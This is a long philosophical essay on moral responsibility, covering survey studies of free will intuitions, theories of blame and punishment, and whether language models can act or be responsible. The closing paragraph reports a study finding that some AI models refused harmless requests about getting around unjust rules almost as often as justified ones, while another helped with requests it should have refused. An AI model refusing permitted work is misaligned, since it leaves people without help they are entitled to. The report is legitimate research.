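Philosophers on both sides claim that common sense supports them, and since the 2000s researchers have tested this with surveys. Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono (2024) review the results in *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*. In work published in 2005 and 2006, Eddy Nahmias and colleagues asked undergraduates who had never studied free will to imagine a supercomputer that can use the laws of nature and the current state of the world to predict everything that will happen. Twenty years before Jeremy is born, it correctly predicts that he will rob a bank. Of those who read this story, 83% said Jeremy was blameworthy. In a version where he saves a child instead, 88% said he deserved praise.

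Being predictable is not quite the same as being determined, so the researchers tried another story, in which genes and upbringing completely cause people's values. One identical twin grows up in a selfish family and the other in a kind one. The majorities were smaller this time, with 60% blaming the selfish twin for doing wrong and 64% praising the other for doing right.

Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe got the opposite result in 2007 when they asked a more abstract question. They described a universe in which whatever happened before completely causes everything that happens next, and 86% of participants said that nobody in such a universe could be fully morally responsible. But when other participants read about Bill, a man in the same universe who burns down his house to kill his wife and children, 72% said that he was fully morally responsible. These answers contradict each other, so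 at least one of the majorities must be wrong.

Nichols and Knobe suspected that anger distorts people's judgement. In a second experiment, 64% of participants held a rapist in the deterministic universe responsible, but only 23% held a tax cheat responsible. Later work has weakened this explanation. A meta-analysis found that emotion had only a small effect, and patients with a form of dementia that blunts emotional reactions also held people responsible in concrete cases.

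In *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019) surveyed 5,268 people in twenty countries and sixteen languages, with a median age of 26. Each participant read one of two stories. In one, a man called Bill kills his family with a bomb in a deterministic universe. In the other, a Frankfurt case, scientists have put a chip in Martin's brain that will make him kill his friend if he decides not to, but he decides to do it on his own. After the researchers excluded people who misunderstood their story, 1,645 remained in Bill's group and 2,525 in Martin's.

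| | Bill, in a deterministic universe | Martin, with the unused chip |
|---|---|---|
| Said he acted freely | 47% | 82% |
| Control (1 to 7) | 3.31 | 5.00 |
| Blame (1 to 7) | 4.67 | 5.90 |
| Punishment deserved (1 to 7) | 5.04 | 5.99 |

Most people therefore agreed with Frankfurt about Martin. Their answers about Bill are more puzzling, since on average they blamed him and thought he deserved punishment while saying that he had little control. People in Europe, the Middle East and the Americas usually judged Martin more harshly than Bill, while participants in mainland China, Hong Kong, India and Indonesia assigned the two men similar blame and punishment. Across cultures, people who did better on a short test of whether they question their first answers were less likely to say that Bill acted freely.

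It is hard to know whether participants in such studies accept determinism for the sake of the story. Almost a third of those who read about Bill failed the comprehension question, compared with about one in eight of those who read about Martin. Thomas Nadelhoffer and colleagues found a similar problem with the supercomputer story. In their study, as Inarimori and colleagues report, 79% of participants who read a concrete version said that the person had free will, but only 27% said this and also gave him no chance of doing something other than what the computer had predicted.

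People who deny responsibility may misunderstand determinism too. Many of them agree that in a deterministic universe a person's wants and decisions have no effect on what she does. That would be a good reason not to blame her, but determinism does not imply it, since her decisions can have causes and still cause her acts. When Dylan Murray and Nahmias rewrote the abstract stories to make this clear, participants were more willing to say that people in them could be free and responsible.

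These mistakes make the surveys weak evidence about whether common sense is compatibilist. The answers about Martin are more reliable, because his story is easier to follow. But they can't settle the dispute over Frankfurt's case, because the story leaves out whether anything determined Martin's own decision, which Kane, Widerker and Ginet would want to know before blaming him.

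## Blameworthiness, blame and punishment

Suppose the greedy nurse understood that killing is wrong, nobody had deceived her, and she could have put the syringe down. She then meets every condition discussed so far and is blameworthy, even if the doctors attribute the death to heart failure and nobody ever suspects her. Blaming her requires someone to find out what she did and respond to it. Punishing her requires someone with authority over her to deliberately make her worse off for it.

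Each step from blameworthiness to blame to punishment is harder to justify than the one before. Blameworthiness is only a fact about the wrongdoer. A colleague's resentment can be unfair because it can hurt her, and a prison sentence may take twenty years of her life.

| | Blameworthiness | Blame | Punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it consists of | A fact about a person and a wrong act | A response, such as resentment, protest or withdrawing from a relationship | A burden that someone imposes on purpose and that expresses condemnation |
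| Who may do it | Nobody has to do anything | People with the standing to blame | A recognised authority, usually the state |
| What justifies it | The act was wrong, and the person had no full excuse or exemption | The person is blameworthy, the evidence is good enough and the response is in proportion | Proof of guilt, a proportionate sentence and a good reason for having punishment at all |
| What its target must be capable of | Understanding and control at the time of the act | The same and, on some theories, understanding the complaint | The same, and understanding the punishment when it happens |

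### What blame is

The simplest theory is that blaming someone is just judging that they are blameworthy, a judgement Zimmerman compares to entering a debit in a person's moral ledger. But Brink and Nelkin (2024) think that we can judge someone blameworthy without blaming them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) gives the example of a criminal who recognises that his partner's crime is wrong and admires him for having the stomach to commit it. Hanna Pickard points out that people also sometimes blame someone who they know is not at fault. The dead patient's son might accept that the nurse could not have known the vial was swapped, and still blame her.

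Philosophers who follow Strawson think the missing element is emotion. On Wallace's theory, we hold someone responsible when we feel resentment, indignation or guilt about what they did, or judge that such a feeling would be appropriate. To *blame* them, we must have the feeling. This explains why the admiring criminal doesn't blame his partner. Sher objects that we can blame Nero for burning Rome without feeling anything about it, and that we can blame people we love without being angry with them. Wallace would say that here we only judge the person blameworthy. That seems right about Nero, but less so about a mother who tells her son, sadly and without anger, that he has treated his sister badly.

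Pamela Hieronymi has a different doubt about emotion. She doesn't think an unpleasant feeling could give blame the seriousness that makes it matter to us. In her view, blame hurts because we learn that someone thinks we showed them ill will, and they could think this quite calmly. Wallace replies that the emotion changes what the judgement expresses.

Scanlon thinks that blame consists in changing a relationship. When we judge that someone has acted in a way that impairs their relations with others, we have reasons to change our attitudes and intentions towards them, and we blame them when we do so for those reasons. If a nurse discovers that a colleague has been stealing from patients, she may stop confiding in him and covering his shifts. Wallace complains that this "leaves the blame out of blame", since she could do both without any sense of condemning him. Wolf points to hot-headed but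 loving families, whose members constantly blame each other without damaging their relationships. Sher adds that most people whose cars are stolen have no relationship with the thief. Scanlon answers that all rational beings stand in a moral relationship to one another, but it is unclear whether such a thin relationship can explain the owner's anger.

Sher thinks that blame combines a belief that someone acted badly with a wish that they had not, and that this explains why blamers tend to get angry and demand apologies. Angela Smith objects that the mother of a criminal may have both the belief and the wish without blaming her son. She thinks that blame is a form of protest, and Hieronymi and Talbert have defended similar views. On Smith's version, the nurse who stops confiding in her colleague is blaming him if she does it to protest against what he did, but not if she does it only to protect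 her secrets. This theory allows for blame without anger as well as angry blame.

But people often keep their blame to themselves, and it is hard to see how anyone can protest without letting others know. Brink and Nelkin raise the same difficulty for theories on which the function of blame is to communicate. Watson suggested that resentment is "incipiently communicative", meaning that it is in some sense meant to be expressed even when it isn't, though he admitted that this sense is elusive. It may also be impossible to explain what moral protest is without mentioning blame, which would make the theory circular.

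Miranda Fricker argues that people do several different things that all count as blame, and she may be right. The choice between the theories still affects whom we can sensibly blame. It may make little sense to make demands of someone like JoJo, but still make sense to protest against what he did or break off a relationship with him.

### Standing to blame

Even a blameworthy person can fairly complain about how someone blames her. It would be absurd to end a friendship over one forgotten birthday, and it is unfair to accuse somebody of theft based only on a rumour. Smith notes that if a wrongdoer is already reproaching herself and trying to change, other people may no longer have a reason to reproach her.

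Some objections to blame are about the person doing the blaming. Suppose a nurse has been stealing morphine, and the colleague who denounces her has been stealing it for years. Everything he says about her is true, but she is likely to answer, "Who are you to blame me?" She can say this without denying that she did wrong, because she is disputing his standing, meaning the authority of a particular person to blame her.

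Philosophers disagree about why hypocrisy has this effect. Wallace thinks that anyone who blames others commits himself to examining his own conduct. On his view, a hypocrite protects himself from disapproval while exposing other people to it, and so treats his own interests as more important than theirs. Kyle Fritz and Daniel Miller agree that this denies people's equality. They argue that because equality gives us the right to blame each other, the hypocrite forfeits that right. Patrick Todd says instead that the hypocrite isn't committed to the rule he invokes.

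Macalester Bell doubts that we should dismiss what hypocrites tell us, and the nurse who stole morphine might well use her retort to avoid thinking about what she has done. Ori Herstein argues that blame gives its target a new reason, much as an order does, and that she may disregard this reason if it comes from a hypocrite. On this account, the nurse doesn't have to answer to her colleague, but she still has the good reasons to stop stealing that she had before he spoke. She would also have to answer to an honest colleague who made the same accusation.

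Complicity can remove standing too. A man who sold the greedy nurse her poison, knowing what it was for, is in no position to condemn her, even if he has never harmed a patient himself. According to G. A. Cohen, a critic can be involved in the act he condemns by ordering it, forcing someone to do it, supplying the means, or leaving the person no reasonable alternative. Watson and Gustavo Beade have asked whether this applies to governments. If a state is partly responsible for the poverty that leads people to steal, it may lack the standing to condemn them. Nicola Lacey and Pickard reply that criminal law is too different from a personal relationship for the comparison to hold. Their reply is easiest to accept for violent crimes, because if the state could not act against a violent man, his neighbours would suffer for its failures.

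A blamer can also lack standing because the wrong is none of his business. Linda Radzik's examples are wrongs that people do to themselves and wrongs within a marriage, a family or a friendship. More disturbingly, Watson's ambivalence about Robert Harris suggests that it may seem self-righteous for me to condemn Harris if only luck makes me better than him. Even so, the parents of the boys he murdered surely had the standing to blame him, whatever they might have become in his place.

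### What makes something a punishment

Hart gave the best-known definition of punishment. In the central case, it has five features:

- It involves pain or other consequences that people normally consider unpleasant.
- It is for an offence against legal rules.
- It falls on an actual or supposed offender, for that offence.
- Human beings other than the offender administer it intentionally.
- An authority set up by the legal system whose rules the offender broke imposes it.

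The word "supposed" means that a court that imprisons an innocent woman by mistake has still punished her. If her patient's son locked her in his cellar, that would be revenge, not punishment in Hart's sense. Hart treated punishment by parents and schools as secondary cases.

Joel Feinberg argued that this kind of definition leaves out the community's condemnation of what someone did, which punishment also expresses. A parking ticket is an unpleasant consequence that an authority imposes for breaking a rule, but it doesn't condemn the driver. Feinberg called such measures penalties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) reports wide agreement with him. It adds that the burden must be intended, which distinguishes a fine from a tax, since a government would raise the same tax money without burdening anyone if it could.

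Feinberg's distinction helps in assessing strict liability, which lets courts convict people of certain offences without proof of fault. In *Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v Storkwain*, a 1986 English case, a pharmacy had supplied drugs on forged prescriptions. Nobody showed that the pharmacist had been dishonest or even careless, but the House of Lords held that the pharmacy had committed an offence. The pharmacist was in much the same position as the nurse with the swapped vial. Defenders of such laws say that they make people in dangerous trades extremely careful, and that the fine is more like a parking ticket than a condemnation. But this offence was a crime that could carry a prison sentence. A law that treats a blameless mistake this severely goes beyond a penalty and punishes someone who is not blameworthy.

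### Why punish anyone?

Hart separated three questions that people often treat as one: why have a system of punishment, whom may it punish, and how much? The same theory need not answer all three.

A deterrent theory judges punishment by its effects. Prison harms prisoners and their families and, according to some sociologists, neighbourhoods where so many people are in prison that informal ways of keeping order break down. On this view, a state should use prison only if it prevents greater harm by deterring potential offenders, and only if no gentler method would work as well. The usual objection is that framing an innocent person could also deter crime. Defenders answer that officials who were allowed to do this would hardly ever use the permission well, so a firm rule against it has better effects. This is probably true, but most people think that framing someone is wrong even when it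 deters crime.

Retributivists justify punishment by desert, which is what someone merits for what they did, regardless of any good that would come from giving it to them. *Positive* retributivists think that desert gives the state a reason to punish the guilty. *Negative* retributivists think only that the state must not punish anyone who doesn't deserve it, or punish anyone more than they deserve. Hart's theory had a similar structure. He justified having punishment by its good effects, but thought that fairness limits whom we may punish and how severely.

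A positive retributivist has to explain why wrongdoers deserve to suffer and why the state should see to it. Herbert Morris and others argued that everyone benefits when people restrain themselves and obey the law. A criminal enjoys this benefit without accepting the restraint, and punishment takes away her unfair advantage. This theory gives the state a clear role, but it is a strange account of murder. The greedy nurse deserves punishment because of what she did to her patient, not because she took a liberty that law-abiding nurses deny themselves. Other retributivists appeal to the resentment and guilt that crimes rightly provoke. But we can think anger is justified and still think we should resist the desire to hurt that often comes with it.

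The philosopher Antony Duff begins with condemnation, which is much easier to justify than punishment. A murderer clearly deserves condemnation, and if her crime wronged a member of a political community, that community has reason to condemn it publicly. But a judge could condemn the crime just by announcing the verdict. English courts can convict someone and grant an absolute discharge, which imposes no punishment. Duff therefore needs to explain why the state should add prison or unpaid work.

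Duff answers that punishment should be a secular penance, which tries to persuade the offender as well as inform her. The burden keeps her attention on what she did, so that she may come to repent and reform, and by bearing it she makes a serious apology to the people she wronged. Critics reply that an apology means little if the state forces it, and that a liberal state should not try to improve its citizens' characters. Duff's theory also has to respect the offender's freedom to remain unpersuaded. It gives a good account of what punishment could be at its best, but most prisons bear little resemblance to what it describes.

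### Intention, outcome and luck

A criminal conviction requires proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, which would be too much to ask of someone who blames a friend. The court also has to fit the sentence to the crime, which raises the question of whether punishment should depend on what the person intended or on what happened.

In *Crime and punishment*, Cushman (2008) gives the example of Hal and Peter, who drink together at a bar and drive home drunk in the snow. Both lose control of their cars. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl. In Massachusetts at the time, Hal could expect a $250 fine, while Peter would face two and a half to fifteen years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, but it is hard to accept either that Peter should only be fined $250 or that Hal should go to prison for hitting a tree.

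To find out how people make such judgements, Cushman wrote eight stories and varied three facts in each. In one story, Jenny is welding metal that her partner in a sculpture class is holding. The versions differ in whether she wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she believes the heat will burn it, and whether the hand gets burned or her partner happens to let go in time. The eight stories had 64 versions in total. Volunteers on a website each read eight of them and rated either how wrong the behaviour was, how permissible it was, how much blame the person deserved, or how much punishment, on a seven-point scale. A separate group of 160 people answered each of these four questions.

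The table shows how much of the variation in people's average ratings each fact explained. Random error and interactions between the facts account for the rest.

| Question | What she believed | What she wanted | Whether harm occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong? | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| How permissible? | 63% | 21% | 3% |
| How much blame? | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| How much punishment? | 38% | 30% | 20% |

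The outcome hardly affected how wrong people thought an act was, but it substantially affected how much blame and punishment they thought the person deserved. People assigned a little blame to someone who caused harm by accident. What the person believed still mattered more than the outcome for all four questions, including the one about punishment.

Cushman then changed the versions in which Jenny does no harm, so that her partner lets go but picks up another piece of hot metal and gets burned anyway. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, she received less blame and punishment in this version than when nobody was hurt. This is peculiar, since her attempt was the same and her partner was worse off. Whether she caused the harm now explained 56% of the variation in blame and 36% in punishment, but only 6% in wrongness.

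Cushman explains this by proposing that people use two processes. In one, they start from a harm and look for whoever caused it, and in the other, they start from an act and consider what the person had in mind. When the partner gets burned on another piece of metal, people see that Jenny didn't cause the burn, which partly offsets their judgement that she meant harm. When nobody gets hurt, there is no harm to trace, so people rely on her intentions alone.

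These results are a problem for the idea that luck cannot affect how blameworthy someone is. The volunteers rated how much blame the person *deserved*, so they were judging blameworthiness, not reporting resentment. But their judgements might be mistaken. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, note that people sometimes infer a bad state of mind from a bad outcome. This is less likely with Cushman's stories, which stated what Jenny believed and wanted, though a reader could still suspect her of carelessness. There are also reasons to punish Peter more than Hal that have nothing to do with blameworthiness. The girl's parents need some public recognition that Peter killed her, and a $250 fine would insult them.

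### Understanding the punishment

The previous conditions mostly concern the time of the act. A person can meet all of them when she commits a crime and then lose her mind while waiting for her punishment.

Alvin Ford was sentenced to death for a murder in Florida in 1974. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that nobody had suggested he was incompetent when he committed the crime, at his trial or at his sentencing. Years later, he developed severe delusions and began calling himself Pope John Paul III. In *Ford v. Wainwright* (1986), the Court held that the Constitution forbids a state to execute an insane prisoner. Justice Thurgood Marshall's opinion relied on reasons from the old common law: such an execution has doubtful value as retribution, cannot deter others by example, and offends humanity. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Execution of Insane Barred by High Court*, Marshall also wrote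 that the ban might protect the prisoner from fear and pain "without comfort of understanding".

Justice Lewis Powell proposed a more definite test, which would protect only prisoners who do not know that they are about to be executed or why. The case of Scott Panetti showed that "knowing why" can mean very different things. In 1992, Panetti put on camouflage, broke into the house of his estranged wife's parents and shot them dead in front of his wife and daughter. He had been in hospital many times for delusions and hallucinations. A Texas court let him represent himself, and his standby lawyer called the trial "a judicial farce". The jury rejected his insanity defence and sentenced him to death.

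Panetti knew that he had killed two people and that Texas said this was why it was executing him. But experts testified on his behalf that he thought this explanation was a sham. He believed that he was caught in a war between demons and angels, and that the state really wanted to stop him from preaching. A federal appeals court ruled that he could be executed, because he was aware of the reason the state had given.

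The U.S. Supreme Court's *Panetti v. Quarterman* (2007) reversed that decision by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that a prisoner can be aware of the state's reason for executing him without rationally understanding it. An execution might make an offender recognise at last how serious his crime was, and it lets the community affirm its judgement of him. Both purposes are in doubt if delusions make him understand his punishment very differently from everyone else. Kennedy added that doubt about a prisoner's competence begins with a psychotic disorder, so the rule does not protect a murderer who is merely callous or remorseless. It would therefore have allowed the execution of Robert Harris, who understood what people held against him and didn't care.

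The Court did not define rational understanding, and it sent the case back to the lower courts. Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that there was no evidence Panetti's condition had changed since 1995, when a jury had found him fit to stand trial. Prosecutors maintained that Panetti was faking. According to Prison Legal News' *Former Death Row Prisoner Whose Case Changed Law Dies*, an appeals court halted his execution on the day it was due in 2014, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that Texas should not execute Panetti, who has since died.

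Kennedy's reasoning fits Duff's theory much better than it fits a simple belief in desert. If Panetti was blameworthy in 1992, his later delusions do not change that, and someone who thinks murderers simply deserve to die has no obvious reason to spare him. But if punishment is a message to the offender, it fails when he cannot understand it. It is then hard to explain why this inability should matter only for executions, because a prisoner with the same delusions would not understand a life sentence either. One possible answer is that a living prisoner may recover and come to understand his punishment, whereas execution removes that chance.

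### Responsibility without blame

Pickard has worked in a clinic for people with personality disorders, many of whom harm themselves, misuse drugs or become violent. She noticed that treatment depends on patients learning to make different choices, so staff have to treat them as responsible for what they do. But many patients already hate themselves, and may relapse or leave if staff blame them.

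Pickard says that good clinicians hold patients responsible without blaming them. If a patient threatens someone in a group, the others ask him to explain himself and may impose a consequence they have all agreed on, such as missing the next meeting, but they don't treat him with hostility or contempt. Pickard distinguishes *detached* blame, which includes the judgement that the patient is blameworthy and may include consequences, from *affective* blame, which adds hostile emotions and a sense of being entitled to them. She wants clinicians to avoid only affective blame.

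A defender of Scanlon or Smith could say that the group does blame the patient, since its members change how they treat him and make clear that they won't accept his threats. This disagreement is partly about the word "blame", but Pickard's distinction still shows that people can take wrongdoing seriously and attach consequences to it without anger.

Lacey and Pickard would like criminal courts to work in a similar way. They argue that angry blame leads people to condemn the whole offender, not just the crime, and that it has contributed to harsh sentences and mass imprisonment. Retributivists answer that anger also shows victims that others take what happened to them seriously. The two settings also differ in that patients usually choose treatment because they want to change, while a convicted robber may not want to. It is therefore unclear how much of the clinic's method would work in a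 prison.

### Punishment without desert

Pereboom and Gregg Caruso go further, arguing that nobody deserves blame or punishment in the basic sense, that is, just for what they did, whether or not blaming or punishing them does any good. They say Pereboom's worry that the ultimate sources of our acts lie outside us applies even if those acts result from chance. Pereboom supports this view with a series of cases in which scientists manipulate someone into committing murder.

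They still have to say what should happen to the greedy nurse. Their answer compares her to someone with a dangerous infection:

1. A person who carries a deadly disease may have done nothing to deserve losing her freedom, but other people may isolate her to protect themselves.
2. People have the same right to protect themselves from a dangerous criminal, so they may detain her even if she doesn't deserve it.
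3. A quarantine may not be harsher or longer than safety requires, and the community owes the carrier decent treatment and whatever help it can give her to recover. The same limits apply to detaining criminals.

Caruso adds that public health is mainly about prevention, so a society that accepts this model should do much more to reduce the poverty, abuse and untreated illness that crime often comes from.

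According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Pereboom would keep forms of blame that protect potential victims, repair relationships or help wrongdoers to improve morally. His later work describes this kind of blame as moral protest without any wish for the wrongdoer to suffer. But if the greedy nurse killed for a single inheritance and can never work in a hospital again, there may be little reason under the model to detain her, because she is no longer dangerous. Many people would find it outrageous to let her go home.

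The opposite problem seems more serious. A quarantine can be justified even if the carrier has done nothing wrong, so it seems we could also detain a man who has committed no crime if he is likely enough to commit one. Pereboom replies that in practice we are bad at predicting violence, that screening people for it would be very intrusive, and that liberty is important enough to rule out detention on weak evidence. He also imagines someone who has involuntarily taken a drug that makes him almost certain to murder somebody within the week. Only locking him up would stop him. Detaining him for a week does seem acceptable, although he is innocent.

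This example works because the danger is nearly certain and the detention is short. Real predictions are much less reliable, and most of the people a real system labelled dangerous might never have hurt anyone. Pereboom can forbid detaining them for that reason, but this protection would weaken as predictions improved. A retributivist can say more simply that nobody may punish them because they have done nothing. Benjamin Vilhauer argues that a sceptic about desert can also give innocent people firm protection, by appealing to the principle that we must not use people merely as means. That principle would rule out framing someone to deter others, but it less clearly rules out detaining a dangerous person, since those who isolate the carrier of a disease aren't using her for anything.

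Saul Smilansky raises the opposite objection. If criminals never deserve to suffer, he argues, then detaining them is a sacrifice we impose on them for our own benefit, and we should make it as pleasant as we can. He calls the result "funishment", and imagines prisons so comfortable that they would deter nobody and would have to hold more and more people. Caruso and Pereboom can reply that we owe people in quarantine decent conditions but not luxury, and that losing one's freedom is unpleasant even in comfortable surroundings. This seems a fair answer, though it means that their model, like ordinary deterrence, relies on people wanting to avoid detention.

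## Agency and moral understanding in AI systems

Pereboom and Caruso would deal with dangerous people much as engineers deal with dangerous machines. When a drug pump delivers a fatal dose, engineers take it out of service, and nobody blames the pump. This attitude less clearly suits AI systems that can now give reasons for what they do.

Suppose a hospital connects a language model to its patient records and drug pumps. The model's output includes a thoughtful paragraph about a patient's pain and a command to triple his morphine. The surrounding software carries out the command, and the patient dies. The pump did not act, any more than a syringe does. If the model did not act either, it cannot have done anything wrong, and we do not need to ask whether it understood what it was doing.

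### Whether an AI system acts

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders defended a permissive answer in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004). They count a system as an agent if it and its surroundings affect each other, it can change its state without an immediate outside prompt, and what happens to it can change the rules by which it responds. They add that the answer depends on which features of the system an observer considers. Someone who sees only the hospital system's inputs and outputs may conclude that it meets all three conditions, since it can run unattended for hours and its replies change with what came before, but an engineer who knows that the model's parameters stay fixed may say that its rules never change.

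Floridi and Sanders call an agent a *moral* agent if it can cause good or harm. They acknowledge that this requires much less than the capacity for moral responsibility. A search-and-rescue dog can be the source of something good without deserving moral credit for it. If an artificial agent causes harm, they suggest modifying, disconnecting or deleting it, none of which requires anyone to blame it. On their view, the hospital system acted and was a source of the patient's death, but it isn't necessarily blameworthy.

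Other philosophers think even this attributes too much to the machine. Deborah Johnson argued in 2006 that computer systems have no intentions of their own, and that any purpose we find in them comes from the people who design and use them. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) similarly call such systems "agentic tools". Such a tool can pursue a goal with some independence, but people set its goals and limits. On this view, the hospital system was trying to relieve pain only in the sense that the hospital was using it for that purpose.

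A functionalist, who thinks that mental states are whatever plays the right causal role, will reply that the origin of a goal doesn't settle whose goal it is now. A sheepdog herds because of centuries of breeding and a farmer's training, but the dog itself wants to get the sheep through the gate, and it changes course if they scatter. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021) also point out in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI* that the programmers of a system that learns often don't know what rules it is following. If the hospital system has learned to raise doses in a way that neither its makers nor the hospital wanted, it seems odd to say that the goal is really theirs. Johnson could answer that a tool with unwanted effects is just a faulty tool. To choose between these descriptions, we need to know what would make a goal the system's own.

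### Keshet's argument from commitment

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, offers an account of what is missing. His argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that can make commitments can be morally responsible.
2. To make a commitment, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its acts as its own.
3. An agent like this has the kind of free will that responsibility requires.
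4. Language models have no such thoughts and cannot regard their outputs as their own acts.
5. Language models therefore cannot be morally responsible.

The first step relies on a familiar contrast. A person who deliberately deceives a friend can defend or disown what she did, whereas someone who hits a friend during an epileptic seizure has nothing to defend. To explain the second step, Keshet compares a person with a thermometer. If I think there is a dog in the yard and there isn't, I am mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C in a freezing room is broken but hasn't made a mistake, because the number means something only to the people who read it. Keshet calls the meaning of my belief intrinsic and the meaning of the thermometer's number derived.

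Keshet's argument depends mostly on its fourth step. He argues that training teaches a language model which words tend to follow which others, without any contact with the things the words stand for, and that picking the next word partly at random is not making a choice. He holds the same view of models that also process images, since studies suggest that they often rely on text and neglect what is in the picture.

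Keshet considers several replies. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that we can treat something as having beliefs and desires whenever this helps us predict it, as when we say that a chess program wants to protect its queen. Keshet answers that a useful way of predicting a system doesn't show that anything matters to it. This seems right, and a chess player who talks this way would probably agree. Keshet's answer to functionalism is weaker. He says that matching a person's inputs and outputs would not prove that a system's internal states mean anything to it. But functionalists also care about how a system works inside, so a machine that only matched our outputs might fail their test too.

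Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller use a theory of this kind from the philosopher Nicholas Shea. Roughly, an internal state represents something in the world if it corresponds to that thing, the system uses the correspondence to produce some behaviour, and a process such as evolution or learning from feedback has preserved that behaviour. No outside interpreter has to assign the state its meaning. Freire and colleagues describe an experiment that fits this theory quite well. Researchers trained a small language model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a pattern inside it that tracked the positions of the pieces, and when they altered the pattern, the model's moves changed.

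Keshet's account of training is also incomplete. He says that models do not generate text during training, which is true of the first stage, but in the later stage developers score replies that the model generates. This later stage is learning from feedback, which is one of the processes that can give a system's states a function on Shea's theory.

Freire and colleagues warn that finding information inside a model does not show that the model understands it. Keshet could accept the Othello result and still deny that the board means anything *to* the model. It is then hard to see what he thinks the model lacks, unless it is conscious experience. He says that a thermometer does not "experience or understand" temperature, but he also says he is neutral about what intrinsic meaning ultimately consists of. If he does mean experience, his argument also needs the claim that responsibility requires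 consciousness.

### Owning what one says

The other half of the fourth step concerns ownership. Keshet notes that a model may generate the claim that people ought to keep their promises and later generate a justification for breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two or treat either as binding. A functionalist can reply that people contradict themselves too, and that a system's ability to detect and correct a conflict comes in degrees. On this view, researchers can test the objection by measuring that ability, and the results might well support Keshet.

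Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, denies that any measurement could settle the matter. On this view, making a commitment means occupying a position among others who can challenge you, demand your reasons and sanction you if you let them down. When a language model outputs "I promise", only people can treat the words as correct, justified or broken, and making the model more capable doesn't change that. Fenoglio acknowledges experiments in which models predict their own behaviour or describe tendencies that developers trained into them. But a system could report accurately on itself without anyone being able to hold it to a commitment.

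This explains why nobody would accept a promise to be more careful from the hospital's AI system in place of one from the hospital. But a community can be wrong about whose promises count. Slaves could still lie or tell the truth in a society that refused to hear their testimony. If that society was wrong about them, it must have been because of something about the slaves themselves, so we still have to ask what a participant must be able to do. Fenoglio leaves open whether future institutions could give artificial systems the standing to make commitments.

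Keshet also objects to compatibilists that statistical correlations, not reasons, govern what a language model does. But a description of a brain in terms of cells and chemicals doesn't mention reasons either. Fischer and Ravizza's test is whether different reasons would have led to a different act. Researchers can apply it much more easily to a language model than to a person, because they can run the same case a thousand times and change one fact.

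### Right answers for the right reasons

Julia Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposed such tests in *Nature* in 2026. Joshua May, a co-author, explains the proposal in an interview with UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news service. The proposal distinguishes moral *performance*, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral *competence*, which is giving them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The hospital system might recommend less morphine because too much would kill the patient, or because similar charts in its training data ended with that recommendation.

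Competence is hard to test for three reasons. The first is that a model may be reproducing an answer from its training text, which includes the standard moral puzzles and decades of commentary on them. Haas and colleagues therefore want new cases that nobody is likely to have discussed. One of theirs involves artificial insemination and makes it hard to say who is whose father or brother.

The second is that many facts affect a moral judgement and many more do not. Lying to your wife is usually wrong, but it may be fine if you are planning a surprise party for her, and it makes no difference whether you do it on a Monday or a Tuesday. A good test would vary both kinds of fact within the same case. The third is that moral standards vary between cultures and professions. Freire and colleagues add that a model can answer from several incompatible moral outlooks in turn, so it may be unclear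 which, if any, a test has measured.

### What the tests have found

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* that most existing tests check whether a model's verdicts match people's and pay too little attention to its reasoning. In *Discerning What Matters* (2025), Hendy, Yanik Guyot and colleagues tried to examine that reasoning. They gave models and people twelve short cases and asked them to pick out the morally relevant facts, connect these to reasons, and build an argument for a conclusion. Judges who did not know who had written each answer rated the models' answers at least as highly as the people's. But the models did worse relative to the people when the researchers added irrelevant detail to the cases.

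Twelve cases is a small sample, and Lazar, one of the researchers, notes in *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* that length and style easily sway human judges. *MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used 1,000 cases, and philosophers wrote detailed criteria for a good analysis of each one. The best models scored between 60% and 70%, but nobody had measured how well people would do, so there was no human score to compare them with.

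Lazar and Menghang Zhu therefore asked models to write the criteria themselves, as the philosophers had done, and the models' versions scored up to 89% against the philosophers'. Removing ambiguities from the philosophers' criteria also improved the models' original scores. These results suggest that current models can analyse a written moral problem about as well as a specialist, but they don't show that the models would notice the problem on a busy hospital ward. As Lazar observes, whoever reduces a real situation to a few hundred words has already identified most of what matters. His laboratory has started to test models on first-person video, but has no human scores for comparison.

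The evidence on stability is mixed. Lazar's laboratory tested the effect of irrelevant details on more cases, generating over 4,000 and keeping 1,000. Models listed the morally relevant facts in each case, then listed them again after the researchers added noise, distractions or an unrelated chat. The two lists largely agreed, although a very small model failed badly when noise was added. Lazar concedes that the test may be too easy to tell good models apart.

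Changes in wording or format seem to cause more trouble. Haas and colleagues cite a study in which models gave different, and sometimes opposite, answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a short reply. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder reported in 2025 that most of the models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leaned towards answering "no" to moral dilemmas. Their advice could therefore reverse when the researchers rephrased the question so that "no" meant the opposite act. People did not show this bias. The models in that study are now old, and newer ones may do better, but a system whose advice depends on how a question is phrased is not responding only to moral reasons.

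A model also has to change its answer when the reasons change. Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali and Lazar tested this with requests for help getting around a rule. In some cases the rule was unjust, absurd or imposed by someone with no right to impose it, and breaking it would harm nobody. In the others, a refusal was clearly justified. OpenAI's GPT models refused at nearly the same high rate in both kinds of case. xAI's Grok helped with many requests it should have refused. Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude distinguished the cases better, though they also refused some harmless requests.

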